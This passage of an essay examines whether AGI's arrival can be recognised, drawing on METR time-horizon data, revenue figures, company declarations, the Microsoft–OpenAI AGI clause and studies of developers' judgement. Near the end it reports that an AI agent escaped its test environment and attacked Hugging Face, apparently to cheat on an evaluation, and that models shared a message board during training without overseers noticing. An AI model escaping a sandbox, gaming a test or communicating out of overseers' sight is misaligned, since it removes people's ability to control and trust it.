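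Critics had long suspected such a gap. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin (2026) objected that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs because a computer can score them, no other people or AI agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thought the sample of human testers was too small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found much shorter horizons on real work, and at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If he is right, the chart exaggerates both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving at ordinary work.

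Reading the line as a steady pace of progress is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in late 2024, so much of the increase between them was in the easier range. The later increase to several hours was probably harder to achieve than it looks on the chart.

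People who track a trend closely can get its direction right and still be years out on the timing. One group measures how long a task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, and Astra was also already close to the top of that test.

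### Money and jobs

AI revenue and spending look a good deal like Christiano's run-up. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and was close to $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported similar sales at Anthropic, based on one source. Four large technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. Capital spending isn't the same as research spending, and these four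 companies buy more than AI equipment, but the direction and rough scale are what he expected.

Use of AI is spreading more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a large effect on a small group, and as the title suggests, it has not spread to the whole workforce.

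None of this comes close to meeting Christiano's test, and it is too early to expect it to. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined reported revenue is about 0.1% of world output. In the example where AI output triples each year, AI starts the four-year run-up at about 1% of human output. If revenue were a fair measure of AI output (it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay) and kept tripling each year, the run-up would begin in about two years. Until then, growth figures would be much the same on Christiano's path as on Yudkowsky's.

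That is awkward for anyone with short timelines, which now includes Christiano. If superintelligence arrives by late 2027, world output can't have doubled over the four years before it, since most of those years have already passed with ordinary growth. His test could still be met if the economy took years to respond to superintelligence, but by then it would no longer be a warning. On short timelines, people would have to see AGI coming from what the models can do or how fast they are improving.

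### What the laboratories see first

METR's chart covers public models, and the strongest models are not public. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and found three models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the third by October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November.

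A delay of a few months matters more the faster AI improves. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a four-month delay means the public sees models with half the horizon of the best ones. If it doubles every two months, the same delay means the public sees models with a quarter of the best horizon.

The hidden models also changed how the trend looked. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but that reading does not hold once the internal models are included.

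METR also thought that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. In 2021 Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI, and that the next doubling might take only another six months. METR's figure is close to that first milestone, though he meant the whole field and METR studied one company. The figure is also based on tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if this is the milestone he had in mind, it arrived well before any change in world output that the public could notice.

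Disclosure can narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. Before METR's report came out, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in its technical report on Haiku 5.5, and six weeks before METR's report it had given a figure of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5. An outsider who read those documents would have seen estimates not far below METR's 1.9 on the same index. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, were surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. OpenAI and Google have also released data on their internal use of AI, which Naam reads as evidence that AI is less capable than the forecasts imply.

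All of this depends on what the companies choose to release. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information in METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason gets stronger as a company learns how to speed up its own research, so the public may learn less about the last steps to AGI than about the earlier ones.

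## There may be no moment of arrival

Seeing the companies' unreleased models would help someone spot the first AGI only if one of those models could be the first. Some people doubt that AGI will have a first example or an arrival date. Others think there may be an exact point of no return, but that nobody would feel anything when we passed it.

### Altman's whoosh

Altman has said since 2024 that AGI would come without much fuss. That year, Windows Central reports, he predicted that it would come within five years and whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society. At the DealBook Summit that December, he said this was because society has a lot of inertia. Perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years, he said, "And then maybe a lot changes", as The Verge quotes him.

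In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to Time. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," a passage quoted in The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon*. Yet he found the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be", with no robots walking the streets and people still dying of disease. In August he called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder notes. Late that year he proposed on a podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and a growing number come to agree. By July 2026 he was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

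Altman went from forecasting AGI to describing it as a past event, without ever naming the day it arrived. His choice of words partly explains this. The Verge pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had started using "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. Altman has since suggested a test for superintelligence: whether a system could do a better job as US president or head of a major company than any person, even one assisted by AI. Lowering a threshold makes it easier to pass quietly, so the fact that AGI passed quietly in this weaker sense is little evidence that superintelligence would too.

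Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow-takeoff camp because of the essay's title. But Christiano expected a slow takeoff to be obvious before AGI existed, while Altman expects most of the disruption to come afterwards. Events give him some support, since the rapid disruption he expected after GPT-4 came out in 2023 didn't happen. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he compares businesses to the customers who kept going to Blockbuster after Netflix started mailing DVDs. In August 2026, a month after announcing the singularity, he concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines."

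His view is also hard to refute, because an uneventful month fits it as well as an eventful one. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new thing AI does as another sign that it has begun.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

When OpenAI released its o3 model in spring 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, and Mollick called the model a "jagged" AGI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that it wasn't crazy to call o3 AGI, but that nothing followed from calling it that.

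They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a true milestone, because the explosion was unmistakable and immediately affected the war and world politics. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be unmistakable or to have such immediate effects.

They argue against an observable threshold by going through the three ways people define AGI. Some definitions refer to AI's impact, such as doing most economically valuable work better than people. But impact depends on the world as well as the system. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run experiments on patients. So a laboratory can't test for this, and people will learn whether a system met the definition only after years of trying to use it. Other definitions refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which nobody knows how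 to observe well. The most common kind relies on behaviour in tests, but developers can train a model to pass a test without making it useful for much else.

Narayanan and Kapoor also guess at why people who say they will know AGI when they see it then disagree. AI's abilities may be general, but people have to make it useful one field at a time, and the gap between ability and usefulness varies hugely between fields. People who judge a new model with different work in mind would therefore reach different verdicts. That would explain Patel's complaint about GPT-6 as a video editor.

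The other half of their argument is that AI can change the economy only as fast as people adopt it. Adoption means developing products, training staff, reorganising firms and changing laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged under 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will also move to tasks it can't yet do, so what counts as "most valuable work" will keep changing.

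The two halves don't depend on each other. The first seems largely right, and the arguments of 2026 support it. The second generalises from a few earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws and habits still change at human speed, which is true of a hospital but less obviously true of a new company with few employees.

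### Bostrom's black hole

Bostrom's comparison sounds like Altman's event horizon but implies something different. In the remarks that The Week quoted in August 2026, the person who falls in notices nothing. This is sound physics if the black hole is big enough, because the stretching force at the horizon is weaker for more massive black holes. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing will ever get out. That is a fact about the future, so no instrument the person carries can measure it at the time.

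A black hole's horizon is a sharp line, and crossing it has enormous consequences, but a person crossing it would feel nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no such line for AI. They agree with Bostrom that people wouldn't feel a moment of arrival, but disagree with him about almost everything else. An astronomer outside the horizon could also estimate its location from the black hole's mass. Bostrom's comparison includes no equivalent measurement for AI, so it gives us no way of knowing which side of the line we are on.

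He saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but did not claim that AI was already fully capable. He thought it lacked the ability to keep learning, and compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

### The declarations of 2026

The year's first big argument about whether general AI had arrived began with a commentary in *Nature* by Chen and co-authors, who declared that large language models already had general intelligence. They defined it as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", meaning ability in many domains and strong performance within them. They judged the models by the standard people use for one another and did not require perfection.

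Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that the argument was circular. Engineers build these models to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so producing it can't show that the models think. This objection is fair for conversation but weaker for tasks where we can check an answer without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code, for example, either runs or doesn't.

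*Nature* also published a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who put a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and co-authors reached their conclusion by weakening the term. People and language models can give the same answer but judge in different ways. In an experiment the reply cites, both rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

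This is good evidence about the models in that experiment, though later models may behave differently. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and treat modest effects as hard to reconcile with general intelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, early economic effects would be modest no matter how intelligent the systems were.

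By September the argument had moved from journals to company heads. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, "I think we've achieved AGI". He then seemed to retreat slightly, according to Field in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*. *The Bridge to AGI*, by pontifexaaman, points out that Fridman had first defined AGI as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang gave no definition when he declared AGI again on 6 September. He credited Astra and promised that 400,000 more AI chips were on the way. According to TechSpot (2026), he sounded both times like a man selling chips. On the day of his second declaration, OpenAI's own chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000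 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees with him on that, but criticizes him for using his list of ten tasks in this argument instead of a definition of AGI he had helped to write. Several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

Brockman's statements were more guarded than the headlines. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether Astra marked AGI's arrival, he told reporters "I think it might be about this model", Fried reports. AGI Society noted that neither he nor Huang had named a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Its list of proposed tests includes Turing's imitation game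 and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

### One model, three answers

Astra's published results are detailed enough to try some definitions on it.

OpenAI's charter defines general AI economically, as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. According to OpenAI's own figures, collected by AGI Society, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated work. These scores don't compare Astra with human workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that no laboratory test could settle the matter. But Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench and more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0, so it has not been shown to outperform people at most jobs, and by this definition general AI has not yet arrived.

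The cognitive definition from the *Nature* commentary requires breadth and depth. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and did well in science, software engineering and cybersecurity. Chen and co-authors had accepted weaker models as AGI months earlier, so Astra plainly meets their standard. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors would want evidence that it copes reliably with situations unlike its training, which these scores don't provide.

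A third approach ignores what a system already knows and measures how efficiently it learns new skills. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure progress towards that. Astra scored 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between moves and 62.7% when it didn't. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the higher score as 98.55% and reports that Astra could carry written notes forward even when its reasoning wasn't preserved.

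On this approach, the answer depends on whether the memory around the model counts as part of the system. With that memory, Astra learns these games about as well as the test can measure, but the model alone scores 62.7%, which leaves a large gap. Huxiu argues that the memory should count, since people also rely on notebooks, calculators and colleagues. But Bostrom asked for more than learning a game's rules within one session, because his recruit would have to remember the lesson the next day.

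Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the solution and Astra only helped check it. Somebody who felt in early September that OpenAI had AGI might have been reacting to both Astra and the internal model.

### The contract that needed a date

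Microsoft and OpenAI had more reason than most to settle the definition of AGI, because for years money depended on it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so someone would eventually have to say where "pre-AGI" ended.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to define AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had replaced the charter's definition with a financial one. Under the reported agreement, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it has little to do with whether a machine can think. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly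 worried about a premature declaration.

The companies announced another approach on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 regardless, and would cover models made after AGI. The companies didn't say in the announcement which definition of AGI the panel would use.

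On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same" (OpenAI (2026)). On 27 April they removed the link between AGI and the contract's terms. The revenue payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcements of the new terms by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) do not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the wording the same way.

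Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had agreed to let an expert panel decide whether AGI had arrived, and within six months they replaced that arrangement with fixed dates. This fits the view that AGI has no usable threshold. But the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so it doesn't prove that experts could never have reached a verdict. The same amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and fixed dates simplify accounting for both companies.

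It also changed the consequences of declaring AGI. Under the October terms, a formal claim of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. After the change, Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without any expert having to agree. When reporters asked him in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

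### A blurred line can still matter

AGI could have large effects even if it has no clear moment of arrival. The Industrial Revolution didn't begin on any particular day, yet it changed nearly everything about how people live.

The effects of general AI could come quickly even if the threshold is blurred. Suppose one person calls AI general when it can do tasks that take a skilled worker an hour, and another waits until it can do tasks that take a month, or about 167 working hours. The second standard is a little over seven doublings beyond the first. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, as in METR's original study, the two will disagree for more than four years. If it doubles every four months, they will disagree for about two and a half years, and if it doubles every two months, for about fifteen months. Faster progress shortens the period of disagreement, even though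 the two definitions stay the same.

Slow adoption is a better argument for slow effects, but only for effects that depend on adoption. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. No business had to reorganise itself for this to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give it by deciding what it can access, and expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep powerful AI under supervision. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But OpenAI had not chosen to give the agent access to Hugging Face. People can lose control of an AI's power by mistake, before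 they have agreed on whether to call it general AI.

AI's effects can also build up without a visible threshold. Huxiu suggests watching for the time when organisations can no longer work without AI, as well as the time when AI can work without people. A firm might redesign its processes around AI, stop hiring juniors, let old skills fade and drop its manual backups because they cost too much. Eventually it couldn't go back, even if its AI had never passed a test for AGI, and no laboratory would have announced the change.

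Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for one kind of threshold, which is AI rapidly improving itself. They doubt this will happen, but say they could be wrong and that it might bring sudden changes, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that AGI could come long before such self-improvement or long after it. Siegler thought the September declaration was mostly marketing and was more interested in OpenAI's remark that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

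## Can people who work with AI sense how close it is?

Even if AGI has no clear moment of arrival, the people who build AI might be able to tell roughly how far off it is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that from inside the company he can "feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down". In 2026 Altman compared the current moment in AI to the first nights of Covid. Early in 2020, while restaurants were still full, people who followed the infection figures could tell that ordinary life was about to stop. If the comparison is right, people in the AI industry are now in a similar position.

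But the people who saw the pandemic coming had case counts as well as a feeling, and anyone could look up those counts and extrapolate from them. So the strength of the comparison depends on what evidence AI insiders have.

### What insiders have to go on

Insiders can use models that the public hasn't seen, such as the three that METR found at Anthropic in the autumn. They can also see how AI changes their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that benchmarks can't replace this experience, because they measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one.

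Daily use also gives people knowledge that is hard to write down. R&D World quotes Brockman on an engineer at OpenAI who could not get a model to handle low-level systems programming. When the engineer gave a later version a design document, it wrote the program, added monitoring and tuned the result until it was what he had hoped for. He could tell that the model met his standards, though he had probably never written them down as a formal test.

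People who work closely with AI sometimes reverse opinions they have stated publicly, which is more informative than steady enthusiasm. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the hype about coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he was writing about a phase shift in what the agents could do.

This sort of knowledge is harder to turn into a date. In the spring of 2026, Brockman told an interviewer that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and would clearly have it within the next couple of years. By early September he was saying he thought OpenAI had reached it. The last stretch may have taken less time than he expected, or his idea of AGI may have become easier to satisfy. An outsider can't tell which, and Brockman may not be able to either.

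### Fluency and money

Marcus thinks insiders are fooling themselves. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that language models are "preying on the Eliza effect", people's tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities. The effect is named after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions. Some users still believed it understood them. If Marcus is right, long daily contact with a fluent system could worsen someone's judgement.

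Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who include Marcus, give a comparison from animal psychology. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. This doesn't show that they understood the idea of a person as we do, but an observer who saw only their right answers might well assume that they did.

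This is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation. It is less of a problem for OpenAI's engineer, who could run the program and see how fast it was.

Marcus also points to money, describing society's investment in the idea that AGI is close as "literally a trillion dollar bet". He said he had been hearing for a quarter of a century that researchers would solve the remaining problems next year with a little more data. People who run AI companies or own shares in them gain if investors think AGI is near. They may sincerely believe it themselves, since people find it easy to believe what would make them rich.

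The usual reply is that many insiders are now asking for a slowdown, which should cost them money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down. Altman agreed, and said this had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

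The reply is weaker than it looks, because a company in the lead gives up little by asking everyone to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft paperwork to go public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. To an investor, "our product is getting dangerously powerful" can sound like a sales pitch. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions "marketing ploy" as one common reading, though he takes Amodei at his word. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, calling it "the new leading model" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

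Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models, so the launch doesn't contradict him. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what the company would otherwise have earned.

Actions that visibly require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither action seems like a way to make money.

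Some of the September alarm, however, was about control and had little to do with how near AGI was. OpenAI's models had been sharing what amounted to a message board for months during training, and the company noticed only after the attack. An engineer could be horrified by this and still think AGI was fifteen years away. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people grew far more alarmed as details like these came out.

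The incentive objection probably fails for Coxon but partly holds for company heads. Even where it fails, we learn only that the person is sincere, and sincere people can still misjudge what AI is doing. Researchers have tested how well people judge this in their own work.

### A trial with sixteen developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed,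 most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

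Outside experts were further off. The researchers described the study to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of them from leading AI companies, and offered payment for accurate forecasts. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. This is evidence against the view that knowing AI well is enough to judge its effects.

The developers could tell fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged how much difference the AI made, which is what an insider's sense of AI progress depends on.

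Developers may have felt faster with AI, even though they were slower, because they mistook easier work for faster work. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. But Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

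They also warned against generalising, because the participants were experts on huge, old projects that they knew intimately, where a model could add little. The same tools might have saved a good deal of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code, so the result isn't evidence that AI was useless in early 2025. The trial does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, even after months of using it.

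### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

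By early 2026, developers who felt faster were probably right that AI was helping, although nobody knows by how much. Karpathy's change of mind over the winter fits this. But developers also reported feeling faster in 2025, when the first trial found that AI slowed them down, so they couldn't tell from the feeling when AI had started to help.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, but the dashboard might hardly matter to the project. People who judge AI's progress by how fast things now get done will therefore tend to overestimate it.

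METR examined the seven people who claimed the largest gains, tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

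The survey relied on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so its medians may not hold for programmers generally. But Anthropic has used similar surveys in its system cards, the official reports that accompany its models. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Mythos used a Slack poll of 130.

### Drastically faster, but less than twice as fast

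Amodei's claim that AI was advancing drastically faster is about the whole field, and he has company data as well as impressions. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, seems to count against his claim. It reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's data on how fast it develops models, and says that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration either.

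METR (2026), an outside tester, also examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic and whether Opus 5.5 now would. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. According to the system card, the external testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

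Amodei's statement and the system card can both be true. "Drastically" could describe a speed-up well short of double, which would still be dramatic to live through. At 1.5 times the old pace, a year's progress takes eight months. The word "sustained" also matters, because Amodei was describing a change that had begun only that summer.

The word "attributable" may matter most. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimated in November, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Most people would call that drastic, but it is below Anthropic's threshold. METR's range was wide, so the speedup from AI could have been above or below the threshold.

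Another of Anthropic's figures sounds more dramatic than a speed-up of less than twofold. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic set out to track how much of its AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

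However, Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the old time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise it and wait for experiments to run. Someone who watched Claude take over a quarter of the research in six months could reasonably feel that everything had changed, even though the overall pace of research had risen much less than that feeling would suggest.

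Some of Anthropic's evidence is not strictly measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for producing such figures, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained in July that models had maxed out the company's autonomy tests, leaving it "going on vibes". If he is right, the official finding also depends partly on insiders' judgement, so we can't use it as a neutral check on Amodei's judgement.

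Mowshowitz did find one clear number in the July document. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's own version of a general capability index, above the older trend and on the steeper one that began with Mythos. This supports Amodei's claim that progress sped up, but he dated the change to the summer of 2026, while METR's data put it in October 2025. He may have meant a further speed-up. If he meant the same one, even the head of Anthropic announced it most of a year after it began.

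### The disappointment over GPT-5

In August 2025 the general mood was that AI was slowing down. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 after a long build-up, and according to R&D World it met considerable backlash from some people. Marcus had predicted that the model would be underwhelming, and later said that "it was just okay". He took this as a sign that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains.

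Some of the reaction had little to do with the model's abilities. The day after the launch, Altman wrote that GPT-5 had seemed much stupider for part of the first day because the component that chose which version would answer each question had broken. Some users were also upset that OpenAI had taken away an older model they liked talking to.

We can compare the mood with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024 and 150 with GPT-5. Astra reached 167 in September 2026.

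GPT-5 therefore added nearly 8 points in eight months, slightly slower than the 15 points a year that Epoch found for the period after April 2024. Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after that April than before it, so the disappointment with AI came during one of its faster stretches.

Many people inferred from GPT-5's unexciting launch that AGI had moved further away, but the index rose another 17 points in the following thirteen months. Critics who had expected GPT-5 to be well above the trend were still right to be disappointed. Marcus could also still be right about scale, because we can't tell from the index whether the later gains came from bigger models or from something else.

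How big an advance GPT-5 seemed depended largely on what people compared it with. It was 24 points above GPT-4, a large gap. But OpenAI had released o1 and then o3 in between, so someone who had spent the summer using o3 saw only the last small step.

### Misjudging exponential growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing series by intuition from numbers or a graph. The answers were far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than 10% of the correct value. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the last, and the value five steps later is over 20,000, so those participants would have answered about 2,000 or less.

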